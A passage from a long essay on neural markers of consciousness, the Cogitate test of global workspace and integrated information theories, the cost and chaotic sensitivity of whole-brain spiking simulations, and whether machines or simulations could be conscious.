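Researchers can also look for a marker without a pulse, using functional MRI. Two brain regions count as functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together, and this can change from one minute to the next. In an invented example, the correlation between two regions over six successive stretches of time is 0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0, 0.9 and 0.5 in one recording, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 in another. Both average 0.5, so a study that measured only the average connection would miss the difference in variance, which is 0.117 in the first recording and 0.003 in the second.

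In 2019 Athena Demertzi and colleagues used this approach to compare healthy people with vegetative and minimally conscious patients from several hospitals. They measured the coordination between every pair of brain regions at each moment, then used software to sort the moments into four recurring patterns. In the most complex pattern, which was common in healthy people and minimally conscious patients, activity in distant regions rose and fell together or in opposition. In the simplest pattern, regions were only weakly coordinated, and their coordination mostly followed the brain's physical wiring. Vegetative patients spent most of their time in this pattern and switched less readily to others.

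Some patients who seem unresponsive can follow instructions in a scanner, such as imagining a game of tennis, and these patients showed the complex pattern more often. Under anaesthesia, the simplest pattern became about equally common in patients with different diagnoses. Both results make it less likely that the difference comes only from the location or severity of the injuries.

The conscious patients could still do more than the unconscious ones, so the pattern might be related to recovering abilities in general. Crone, Lutkenhoff and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics* by scanning patients about a week after a severe brain injury and again six months later. One group regained consciousness between the scans, while the other was already conscious at the first. Both groups' abilities improved by about the same amount,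 but only the first group went from unconscious to conscious.

The team divided the brain into 43 regions and calculated how strongly each was connected to the others in short, overlapping stretches of the scan. In the first scan, the strength and clustering of these connections varied more over time in conscious patients than in unconscious ones. Six months later, when everyone was conscious, the difference had disappeared. Variability had increased in the patients who regained consciousness but not significantly in those who only became more responsive.

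We would expect this result if changing connectivity goes with consciousness itself. But the team had to exclude 37 of 55 patients, mainly because they had moved in the scanner or had badly deformed heads. The remaining 18 were too few to rule out a modest change in the group that was conscious throughout. The doctors also judged who was conscious by voluntary behaviour, such as obeying a command, so the study separates consciousness from further improvement in behaviour but not from behaviour altogether.

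These scans, like those of amputees, were too slow to detect a temporal signature. Both studies found patterns of coordination between brain regions, which a record of timing alone would not include.

### Global workspace theory and its timing

Global workspace theory makes more specific claims about timing. The brain can partly process a word or a face without the person being aware of it. According to the theory, this early processing stays in specialised areas. If the signal is strong enough and the person attends to it, the signal sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity called ignition, in which long-range connections make the information available across the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process.

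For years the best-known evidence was the P3b, an EEG wave that starts around 300 milliseconds after a stimulus when people report having seen it. Comparing seen and unseen stimuli is a good way to look for markers of conscious content, but people also have to choose and prepare an answer. *Emergent flow theory* describes a continuing dispute over whether the P3b reflects conscious experience or the task of reporting it, particularly in experiments that don't ask for reports.

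Researchers' choice of methods has probably shaped the evidence for other theories too. Mudrik (2025) cites a survey which found that one could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. In response, supporters of rival theories began to design experiments together and to agree in advance which results would count against each theory.

### The Cogitate experiment

The largest of these adversarial collaborations, Cogitate, compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory (IIT). Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Nature*, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace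 and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The study had 256 participants. The team scanned 120 with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The other 34 were patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forward. Participants watched for a few targets, such as a particular face. The main analyses used pictures that were irrelevant to this task, so the results would reflect seeing a picture more than acting on it.

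Suppose a face stays on the screen for 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, then relative silence, then another ignition after it vanishes, when the person's experience changes to a blank screen. The person could still experience the face continuously during the silence, because the first ignition would set the content of the experience until the second changed it. IIT's supporters predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the person sees the face.

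| | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents content | Prefrontal cortex as well as the back | Mainly the back, with nothing added by the front | Category in both places; orientation clearly only at the back; the front added nothing |
| How long | Short bursts when a picture appears and disappears | As long as the picture is visible | At the back, lasting activity at a few sites; at the front, a burst only when the picture appeared |
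| Links between areas | Brief, with the prefrontal cortex | Lasting gamma synchrony within the back | Neither on the agreed measure; brief links on another measure |

In the patients with electrodes, software could use activity at the back of the cortex to identify whether someone was looking at a face or an object with over 95 per cent accuracy, for roughly as long as the picture was shown. With prefrontal activity, accuracy was about 70 per cent and lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. This difference in duration fits IIT. But only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was shown, including eight of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Most responded briefly when the picture appeared.

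The prefrontal cortex also responded when a picture appeared, at 123 of 655 electrodes, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method could detect such pairs, since it found them at ten electrodes in visual areas. The prefrontal recordings also didn't reveal which individual face or object a person was looking at, though the person could presumably see which one it was.

IIT failed most clearly on synchrony. Its supporters had predicted that areas responding to faces or objects would stay synchronised with early visual areas in the gamma range. The team found synchrony, but it was slower than 25 Hz, lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was mostly a by-product of both areas responding to the picture. After half a second, the back of the cortex also lost information about which way a face was turned, although the face was still on the screen. So even at the back, how long the brain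 actively represented something did not simply match how long people saw it.

### How each side responded

IIT's supporters emphasised the two predictions that had largely succeeded. They attributed the missing synchrony mainly to electrode placement, since only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas and 472 were in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the relevant synchrony might be slower than gamma. The shortage of electrodes in early visual areas is a reasonable explanation, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that it is possible. The suggestion of slower synchrony was made after the results were known, so it is less convincing until a new experiment confirms it.

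*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply defending the workspace theory, stresses the burst when a picture appears, which occurred even when the picture didn't matter to the task. It places that burst in a predicted window of 200 to 800 milliseconds, wider than the window the two sides had agreed on for Cogitate. The reply also objects that everyone saw every picture, so the experiment couldn't test the theory's central claim, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

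That objection is right about what the experiment didn't test, but the prediction still failed. If people have an experience while the activity that a theory requires is missing, that activity isn't necessary for the experience, even without a comparison with unseen pictures. The participants were also awake throughout, so the results concern markers of what a person is conscious of, not of whether the person is conscious.

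Ferrante and colleagues tested claims about where in the human brain each theory applies, not the theories' basic ideas, and they did not calculate Φ. They note that supporters could change those claims and keep the mathematical or computational core. For example, a workspace theorist could give up the special role of the prefrontal cortex and still hold that consciousness is global sharing of information.

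In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers a crate of fine wine that science would locate the seat of consciousness within 25 years. Chalmers won, as Nautilus reports in *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*. The 2026 review *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that Cogitate's more important lesson is about measurement, because several theories make the same predictions about the brain and no result can then tell them apart.

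More tests are under way. Cogitate has published plans for a second experiment using MRI and MEG. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Animal experiments can record single neurons, which the human study couldn't. Animals can't describe their experience, though, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour.

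### Place and connection

None of the successful markers is purely temporal. PCI comes closest to ignoring location, because Casali's team sorts the rows of the grid by how active each place was, so swapping the names of two brain areas would not change the score. But the score does depend on many places responding differently from one another. In the invented grids, the uniform response gives every area the same sequence in time, and it scores no higher than a response in one area.

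Brain damage shows more directly that location matters. The cerebellum, at the back of the head beneath the cortex, contains more neurons than any other part of the brain, yet Koch and Tononi report that widespread damage to it has no effect on consciousness. Damage to the fibres that connect areas of the cortex can abolish consciousness. If a temporal code could work anywhere in the brain, the cerebellum should be able to produce one. Dresp-Langley could reply that the cerebellum lacks suitable resonant loops, but then the wiring would be part of the explanation.

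In the replay described by Gidon and colleagues, neurons' activity would no longer depend on the connections between them. If someone made a sleeping person's neurons repeat activity recorded while the person was awake, every measure of ongoing activity would have its waking value, including Demertzi's patterns and the variability that Crone's team measured. But a magnetic pulse would have no effect, because the clamps would hold every neuron to the recording, so PCI would be at its lowest. The two kinds of marker agree in ordinary brains, where the same connections produce both the ongoing activity and the response to a pulse. We therefore can't use their success in patients to determine which would correctly indicate whether the person is conscious during the replay.

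### Why a marker can't settle the question for a machine

Researchers have checked the perturbational complexity index (PCI) against what people say about their experience, in brains with the same kinds of cells and much the same wiring. They have no independent way to check it in a machine. Similarly, doctors treat a temperature of 39°C as a sign of infection in a person, though not in bath water, because human bodies regulate their temperature in the same way and doctors have checked the sign against other evidence of infection.

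Machines can already produce some of the markers of consciousness. In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) simulated a simplified whole human brain and disturbed it as a magnetic pulse would. The simulated response was complex only when the model's spontaneous activity kept reorganising itself. They then found the same connection in 15 people who were awake or had received anaesthetics. This is useful evidence about brains and may spare patients the magnetic pulse, but nobody takes the simulation's complex response as a reason to think it was conscious.

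A machine could also miss a marker merely because it runs slowly. In waking people, PCI rises substantially only after the first 100 milliseconds. A simulated brain running at one-fifteenth of normal speed would complete only 20 milliseconds of its response in the 300 milliseconds that the standard test allows, so it would score low. If researchers waited 4.5 seconds instead, the score could match a waking person's. A functionalist would insist on the longer wait, but someone who thinks that physical time matters would object to it, so the researchers would have to take a side before they could calculate the score.

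Ignition raises a similar problem. *Beyond mimicry* proposes testing for it in artificial systems by checking whether information processed in one part suddenly becomes available to many others. It warns that a test must distinguish global sharing from a program that merely passes information along in stages. Even a clear positive result would be evidence of consciousness only to someone who already accepts that global sharing is enough. Under IIT, a conventional computer could pass the test and still have almost no integrated information.

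In 2008, Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by showing it a film still in which a man points a gun at another, who has his hands up, in front of shelves of bottles. They argued that a conscious machine should be able to say that this is a robbery in a liquor store, and to do as well as a person on any other scene. They wrote that no machine came close. Current AI models routinely describe pictures like this, yet IIT's supporters have not concluded that the computers running them are conscious.

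## How much of a brain's dynamics can be simulated

Researchers usually imitate a brain's activity with a spiking simulation, a program that tracks the voltage of each model neuron and calculates when it fires. The largest simulations now have as many neurons as a human brain, but they assign individual connections by statistical rules because nobody knows how an actual person's neurons connect. This limits how closely they can match a brain.

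### How a spiking simulation works

The largest simulations mostly use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In this model, incoming signals push a neuron's voltage up or down, and charge leaks away so that the voltage drifts back towards its resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Between spikes, the voltage *V* follows the equation

$$\tau\frac{dV}{dt}=-(V-V_{\text{rest}})+R\,I(t),$$

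where *τ* is the time constant of the leak, *R* is the resistance of the cell's membrane and *I*(*t*) is the incoming current.

A digital computer advances in steps. Suppose each incoming spike raises the voltage by a fixed amount *w*, and *n* spikes arrive during a step of length Δ*t*. The rule is then

$$V_{\text{new}}=V-\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}(V-V_{\text{rest}})+nw.$$

This example uses an invented neuron with a resting voltage of −65 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts and a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Each incoming spike adds 6 millivolts, much more than a typical synapse contributes, to keep the example short. The simulation runs in steps of 1 millisecond, and at each step the voltage moves a tenth of the way back to rest. The two runs differ only in when the third spike arrives.

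| Time (ms) | Voltage with spikes at 1, 3 and 5 ms | Voltage with spikes at 1, 3 and 4 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −65.0 | −65.0 |
| 1 | −59.0 | −59.0 |
| 2 | −59.6 | −59.6 |
| 3 | −54.1 | −54.1 |
| 4 | −55.2 | reaches −49.2, fires and resets to −65.0 |
| 5 | −50.2 | −65.0 |
| 6 | −51.7 | −65.0 |

In the first run, the voltage peaks just below the threshold and the neuron doesn't fire. In the second, the last spike arrives one millisecond earlier and the neuron fires. The program then passes the new spike to every neuron this one connects to, after the delay the model assigns to each connection.

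The integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a single point, but real neurons receive most of their input on branching dendrites, which can produce their own local spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that dividing each neuron into two to five compartments may reproduce much of this dendritic behavior. More detailed models also include the channels that let charged particles through the membrane, and can take over a thousand arithmetic operations per neuron for each simulated millisecond, compared with 4 to 40 for an integrate-and-fire neuron.

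Large simulations usually leave out several other things:

- neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which change how whole groups of neurons respond
- glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which influence the activity of neurons
- plasticity, the changes in synapses that come with use and learning
- the electric fields through which neurons weakly affect their neighbours without a synapse

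Leaving neuromodulators out of a model of conscious states is a serious omission, because the brain releases different mixtures of them during waking, dreaming and deep sleep. Modellers could add most of these features, but nobody knows which ones a faithful model needs. They can't avoid the problem by simulating every atom, because such simulations typically cover no more than a few millionths of a second, even for a single ion channel.

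### The cost of 300 milliseconds

A conscious state lasts about 300 milliseconds in the time-bin model. We can estimate the computation needed to simulate a human brain for that long using Feng and colleagues' counts of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds.

The firing rate is harder to choose, because nobody has measured the average across a whole human brain. The estimate here uses ten spikes a second, which may well be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate very roughly that a fly's energy supply limits its neurons to an average of about four spikes a second.

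| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 300 ms ÷ 0.1 ms | 3,000 |
| Neuron updates | 86 billion × 3,000 | 258 trillion |
| Spikes delivered through synapses | 100 trillion × 10 per second × 0.3 seconds | 300 trillion |
| Memory for synapses | 100 trillion × 12 bytes | 1.2 petabytes |
| Memory for neurons | 86 billion × 12 bytes | about 1 terabyte |

The 12 bytes for each synapse hold the receiving neuron's address and the connection's strength and delay. Storing all the synapses would fill the memory of about 4,200 graphics processors with 288 gigabytes each. The number of deliveries is for a program that processes a synapse only when a spike passes through it. Updating every synapse at every step would take a thousand times as many operations.

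Simulating the neurons takes about a quadrillion operations, at 40 per neuron per millisecond, and the deliveries might require about as many again. The fastest supercomputers can perform more than a quintillion operations a second, so in theory they could do the arithmetic for the 300 milliseconds in about two milliseconds.

In practice, simulations of this size run much more slowly than a brain. Delivering a spike takes little arithmetic, but the processor has to fetch data from an unpredictable place in memory, and many spikes have to travel between processors. Feng and colleagues reached only about 1 per cent of their hardware's theoretical maximum speed.

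The best figure for actual speed comes from the Digital Twin Brain, a simulation with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran 65 to 118.8 times slower than real time in tests with average firing rates of 7 to 30 spikes a second. At that pace, 300 milliseconds of brain activity takes 20 to 36 seconds to simulate.

This is still a large improvement. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier simulation on Japan's K computer, with only 1.86 billion neurons, took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second. Graphics processors are part of the reason. In most of the tests in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), they ran networks about ten times as fast as an established program on ordinary processors, though the networks differed slightly. Feng's team says its largest run took about 48 minutes to compute but doesn't say how much brain time it covered,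 so we can't compare its speed with a real brain's.

Feng and colleagues also avoided storing the synapses. Their program draws each neuron's connections from a random-number generator. When a neuron fires, the program restarts the generator from the same starting number and gets the same connections. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to about a fifth.

The method works only because the connections are random and never change. A copy of a particular person's brain would have to store that person's connections, since no short formula generates them. Obtaining them would require images of the whole brain detailed enough to trace every synapse. Zanichelli's team estimates that these images would occupy 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, around two million times the memory estimated above for running the model.

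### What the largest models take from real brains

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. They scored existing models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all of them. The models with realistic wiring simulate small brains, and most of the wiring in human-sized models is invented.

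| Model | Size | Based on measurements | Assumed | Check against real brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (2024) | 127,400 neurons, over 50 million synapses | Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | A single scale for converting synapse counts into strengths; no spontaneous firing | 91 per cent accuracy on 164 predictions |
| Human cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | Cell densities and the thickness of layers | Individual connections, chosen by distance | Resting firing rates and an eye reflex |
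| Digital Twin Brain (2024) | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | Density of neurons and large-scale wiring, from brain scans | Individual connections and the number of synapses per neuron | Correlation with functional MRI |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | Volume of grey matter and large-scale wiring, from brain scans | Individual connections, their strengths and their delays | No numerical comparison with recordings |

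Philip Shiu and colleagues built the fly model from a complete map of one fly's brain. They used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. They had to fit only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, which they set so that strongly stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would make a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

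They then compared the model's predictions with experiments on real flies, for example by silencing a neuron in both and checking whether the fly still fed or groomed. This is the most convincing check in the table because it tests causation. A model with the wrong connections could match a recording by luck, but would be unlikely to predict the effects of so many interventions.

Still, the tests concerned which neurons matter for feeding and grooming, so a model could pass them even if its spikes were several milliseconds off. The model fly's brain also has no activity until someone stimulates it. On Northoff's theory, consciousness needs a background of spontaneous activity, which this model lacks however well it predicts feeding.

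In early 2026 a company called Eon Systems connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that this was the first full brain emulation to produce several behaviours. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly more modestly, as a work in progress. Shiu, who also co-wrote the report by Zanichelli's team, owns shares in Eon.

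Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the simulated brain is accurate. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control a simulated fly, and it reproduced real flies' walking and flight without a model of the fly's brain. Maps of the brain alone leave out its connections with the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map published in June 2026 that includes these connections. The map shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which a model restricted to the brain would leave out.

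Mammalian brains are much harder to model. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model neurons were more detailed than integrate-and-fire neurons. Feng and colleagues cite the simulation for its size and computing performance, which don't measure how closely its activity resembled a mouse's. At the time of Zanichelli's report, the largest piece of mouse brain with densely mapped wiring was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. Modellers therefore have to infer most of the wiring in a whole-cortex model from other data.

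Of the human-sized models, the cerebellum model has had the best functional test, a simulation of the reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The relevant simulated neurons varied their firing between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range of 20 to 100 found in various animals. That range is wide, so the test wasn't very demanding. Damage to the cerebellum also seems to have little effect on consciousness.

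The Digital Twin Brain simulated a person judging pictures and matched functional MRI scans with a correlation of about 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. The match is partly due to fitting, because the team had adjusted the model's settings to those scans. Functional MRI also measures a blood-oxygen signal that takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and very different spike patterns could produce the same signal. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model's timing is right over 300 milliseconds.

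For CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" version and an "epileptic" one. Firing was steadier in the normal version and more clustered in the epileptic one. They describe this difference as consistent with disrupted signalling in epilepsy, but they don't compare either version with a person's recorded spikes. They acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations doesn't match functional MRI well.

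The German JUPITER supercomputer may soon run something similar. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, researchers at Jülich showed that it could run a spiking network with 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cerebral cortex. They plan to combine models of smaller brain regions into one simulation, which should be better grounded than a random network of the same size. So far, though, they have mainly shown that the computer can handle a network that large.

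More computing power won't provide the missing data on how the human brain is wired. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of them when they released the data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging an entire human brain within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

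### How one extra spike spreads

Even with complete wiring, a simulation would soon stop matching the original brain spike for spike. In the worked example, a one-millisecond difference decided whether a neuron fired. If it fires, its spike can alter the timing of spikes in many other neurons, and those changes spread to still more neurons.

In 2010 Michael London and colleagues measured this effect in the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They recorded from inside neurons in living rats and estimated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 extra spikes in the next round and almost 22,000 in the one after. The total doesn't grow like this because extra activity also makes some neurons inhibit others. The overall firing rate can therefore stay about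 the same while the exact pattern of spikes changes completely.

Large simulations are sensitive in the same way. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with 3.5 million neurons and over 42 billion synapses. The effect of a single changed spike spread through it almost as fast as the delays between neurons allowed.

To see what this does to prediction, suppose that a small error doubles every *d* milliseconds. An error that starts at size *δ*₀ then grows to

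$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,2^{t/d}.$$

If the doubling time *d* is 10 milliseconds, a value chosen for illustration, errors double 30 times in 300 milliseconds and grow about a billionfold. Computers often store numbers to an accuracy of one part in 2²⁴, or about 17 million. After 24 doublings, or 240 milliseconds, a rounding error in the last digit would be as large as the number itself. Two computers running the same model of the same brain could therefore differ in almost every spike within a quarter of a second, just because they rounded differently.

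In practice, a simulation could not copy the exact trajectory of one person's brain activity for more than a moment, because rounding errors would double every 10 milliseconds. Any errors in the modeller's measurements would grow at the same rate. A longer number format would make the initial rounding errors smaller, but each extra binary digit would keep the simulation accurate for only another 10 milliseconds.

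Producing activity of the same *kind* is much easier. Weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks because small errors grow, but climate models can still predict that July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a simulated brain could diverge from a person's exact spikes and still have the right firing rates, rhythms and responses to stimuli. But its underlying settings would have to be right. A climate model with the wrong amount of sunlight gives the wrong climate, and a brain model with the wrong balance of excitation and inhibition might produce seizure-like activity.

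Even if someone could restore a person's brain to exactly the same state twice, random molecular events would soon make the two runs diverge. It would be unreasonable to demand that a copy match the original more closely than the original would match itself. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested accepting any difference smaller than the brain's own "noise floor", the variation between repeated runs of the same brain.

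Applying that standard requires repeated recordings, which researchers can make in small animals. In one current test, ZAPBench, a program receives 10 seconds of activity from a larval zebrafish's brain and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. ZAPBench uses only one reading a second, so it can't test predictions of spike timing.

Sensitivity is also a problem for the time-bin model. If one stray spike could ruin a temporal signature, living brains couldn't use signatures reliably. London and colleagues calculated that small disturbances, once amplified, make a neuron's voltage fluctuate randomly by roughly 2 to 4.5 millivolts. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, unless large groups of neurons fire together strongly enough to overcome the noise. When they looked for such events, they found very few.

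That is evidence against precise signatures in ordinary cortical activity, but the team recorded from one sensory area in rats, and other studies have found useful information in spike timing. Dresp-Langley and Durup could also say that a signature depends on many neurons firing together, but they would then have to explain why London's team so rarely saw this happen.

### Whether a computer could calculate the dynamics at all

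Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness isn't computable, even in principle. In Campero and colleagues' summary, they hold that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between the brain, the body and the environment, in which small differences grow as they do in the example above. Engineers design digital computers to suppress such effects, and a computer can at best approximate the solutions of the equations that describe them.

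Chaos alone doesn't support that conclusion. Mathematicians call a quantity computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. A program can do this for many chaotic systems if it is given a precise enough starting state and uses enough digits. In the doubling example, predicting another 300 milliseconds takes 30 more binary digits. The precision needed grows with the length of the prediction, but it is always finite. Nobody could measure a brain that precisely, but this doesn't make its dynamics uncomputable.

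In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved the stronger result that, for some waves, a program can compute the starting shape to any desired accuracy, but no program can do the same for the height at a certain later time and place. Their example is a wave that starts with an endless series of finer and finer ripples. When the ripples meet at that place, the height of the wave encodes the answer to a problem that no program can solve. So a simple physical law can, at least in theory, turn a computable state into one that isn't computable.

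This mathematical result shows that a computer cannot calculate everything that follows from a precise equation. But it depends on a carefully constructed starting state with infinitely fine detail. To apply it to consciousness, someone would have to show that brains contain such states and that experience depends on them. Campero and colleagues treat both as open questions, and nobody has given evidence for either.

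Noise makes it unlikely that brains depend on infinitely precise voltages. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and synapses sometimes fail to release their chemicals. If a mental process depended on the hundredth decimal place of a neuron's voltage, this noise would destroy it at once. A computer that divides a range of 100 millivolts into 17 million steps can represent differences of about 6 billionths of a volt. Even the smallest fluctuation that London's team calculated is more than 300,000 times larger. A simulation therefore doesn't need infinite precision to produce the kinds of activity that a noisy brain can produce reliably.

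A program generates its "random" numbers by a rule, so they may not count as real noise. If that mattered, engineers could connect the computer to a physical source of randomness, such as the electrical noise in a resistor. The simulation still wouldn't reproduce the particular random events in one person's brain, but that brain wouldn't repeat them either if it started again from the same state.

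The noise reply doesn't affect the separate claim that experience requires analogue processing for its own sake, however accurate a digital simulation is.

A weaker objection is that consciousness is computable but would take impossibly long to compute. According to Campero and colleagues, some critics think the time needed could grow faster than exponentially with the size of the problem. Spiking simulations show no sign of this. In the estimate above, doubling the number of neurons and synapses would about double the work, as would doubling the simulated period. Adding compartments and ion channels might multiply the work by a few hundred, but it would still grow in proportion to the size of the brain. The objection would succeed only if the brain depended on some process that is much harder to compute and that even the detailed models leave out.

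Landgrebe and Smith have a better case if their argument is about what we know. Because brains are noisy, a simulation can tolerate small arithmetic errors, but not a missing neuromodulator or a synapse with ten times its real strength. Researchers can find such mistakes in a fly model by silencing neurons one at a time in living flies and comparing the results with the model's. They can't do that throughout a human brain, so a human model could have the wrong dynamics without anyone being able to tell.

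## How context and personal history shape the pattern

A person's brain activity depends on what is going on around them and on everything they have learned. So even if engineers could simulate a whole human brain, someone might object that the pattern behind one person's conscious state belongs to that person's life, and that no machine has lived it. In 2023 Dresp-Langley made an argument of this kind, that no AI was ever likely to match human consciousness because none could match the learning that feeds it. On her account, an algorithm for consciousness would have to do five things:

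- produce temporal patterns like those of signals reverberating between distant parts of the brain
- separate the temporal signature of a signal from information about where in the brain it came from
- select temporal patterns less and less arbitrarily, in a network that keeps developing as a brain does
- go on learning for life, keeping its representations stable although its input varies endlessly
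- make all non-conscious processing explicit

She adds that the machine would need to represent the past, present and future of long chains of events, and to emulate pleasure, pain and moods.

Reverberation and the separation of time from place come from the time-bin model, so only people who accept that model need to treat them as requirements. Reverberation is easy to program, since any simulated loop of neurons will do it. Separating time from place is harder, mainly because nobody has explained how a brain does it.

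The demand for development conflates having a certain organisation with having acquired it in a certain way. A copy of an adult brain would start with the patterns left by decades of selection, so it wouldn't need to repeat the selection unless the process itself matters, and the list includes no reason why it should. In one place Dresp-Langley asks for a network structure "identical" to the human brain's, from the synapses upwards. A machine with that structure would already have most of what the other items on the list require.

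Lifelong learning doesn't seem necessary for a conscious state either. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events for the remaining 55 years of his life. He could still learn some skills, so his brain hadn't stopped changing, but nobody doubted that he was conscious. A state that lasts 300 milliseconds also leaves little time for learning.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "consciousness". Dresp-Langley defines it as the self's capacity to know and analyse its own existence in space and time, and to project this into the future. She thinks that only humans have it and that other animals are at most aware of their surroundings. Her definition is much narrower than phenomenal consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be the subject. A dog in pain wouldn't meet it, and neither would many dreamers, who rarely stop to consider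 their situation. Yet she also says that people who dream intensely are definitely phenomenally conscious. Her list is more convincing as a set of conditions for matching human self-reflection and creativity than for having any experience at all.

She also states her conclusion more strongly in the abstract than in the main text. In the main text, she says that no currently known AI system has the required potential, which a list of missing features can support. In the abstract, she says that none is ever likely to have it, and for that she would have to show that engineers can't supply the features. She writes that people assert the uniqueness of human consciousness to justify keeping control over machines, which may be a good reason to want the conclusion but isn't evidence for it.

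### Making non-conscious processing explicit

The last demand is the strangest because people don't meet it. Nobody experiences the processing that turns two flat images on the retinas into a scene with depth. Dresp-Langley herself says that most of the brain's hierarchy of processes will never be available to consciousness. She reasons that engineers could write the code only if someone had uncovered the whole chain of non-conscious steps, and that a brain able to uncover the chain would have conscious access to it.

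A process can be explicit to a programmer without being explicit to the simulated person. A program that simulates a neuron stores its voltage at every step, and the programmer can print the numbers, but this gives the simulated person no knowledge of their neurons. The program could also track every signal that sets the width of the person's pupils, and that person would be as unaware of the process as anyone else. A simulation that gave the person access to all of this would be a worse copy of a human being.

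The programmer doesn't need to understand the steps either. The fly model, for example, predicted which neurons matter for feeding, although nobody had written down the rules by which a fly decides to feed. A simulation still has to include the non-conscious parts of the brain as well as the conscious ones. Measuring them is a large practical problem, but every brain simulation faces it.

### A smell that changes with learning

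The same stimulus doesn't produce the same pattern in every brain, or even in one brain at different times. Some of the best-known evidence comes from rabbits. In *The Physiology of Perception*, Walter Freeman (1991) described recordings from their olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. His team laid a grid of about sixty electrodes over the bulb's surface. They trained thirsty rabbits to lick for water when they smelled certain odours, and recorded the electrical activity as the animals sniffed.

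Each sniff set off a burst of rhythmic activity. The wave had almost the same shape at every electrode, but it was stronger at some than at others. The odour could be identified from this pattern of strength across the electrodes, but not from the wave's shape, which changed from one sniff to the next even when the odour stayed the same.

These maps depended on what the rabbit had learned. After a rabbit learned to recognise sawdust, sawdust had a characteristic map. The team then taught the rabbit to recognise banana, and when they brought back the sawdust, its map was different, even though the chemicals reaching the nose hadn't changed.

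The rabbit's expectations also affected the pattern. *A Neural Model of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hippocampal Theta Rhythms* (2021), which reviews the early experiments, reports that an expected scent amplified activity in the olfactory cortex until a synchronised rhythm spread across the tissue, while an unexpected scent suppressed it. The review describes the resulting code as a temporal sequence of spatial patterns. This is hard to reconcile with a purely temporal code, because the spatial patterns carry the information that the timing organises.

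Later experiments on rodents confirm that learning changes the bulb's responses. They also help to separate the possible causes, one of which is that an animal sniffs differently once it has learned what a smell means. Jordan, Fukunaga and colleagues (2018), in *Active Sampling State Dynamically Enhances Olfactory Bulb Odor Representation*, recorded from inside individual neurons while mice learned. Responses changed as early as the first sniff, and the changes closely matched new sniffing strategies that motivated mice developed. But when the researchers provoked fast sniffing in other circumstances, the extra airflow wasn't enough to account for the changes. Signals from elsewhere in the brain presumably contribute.

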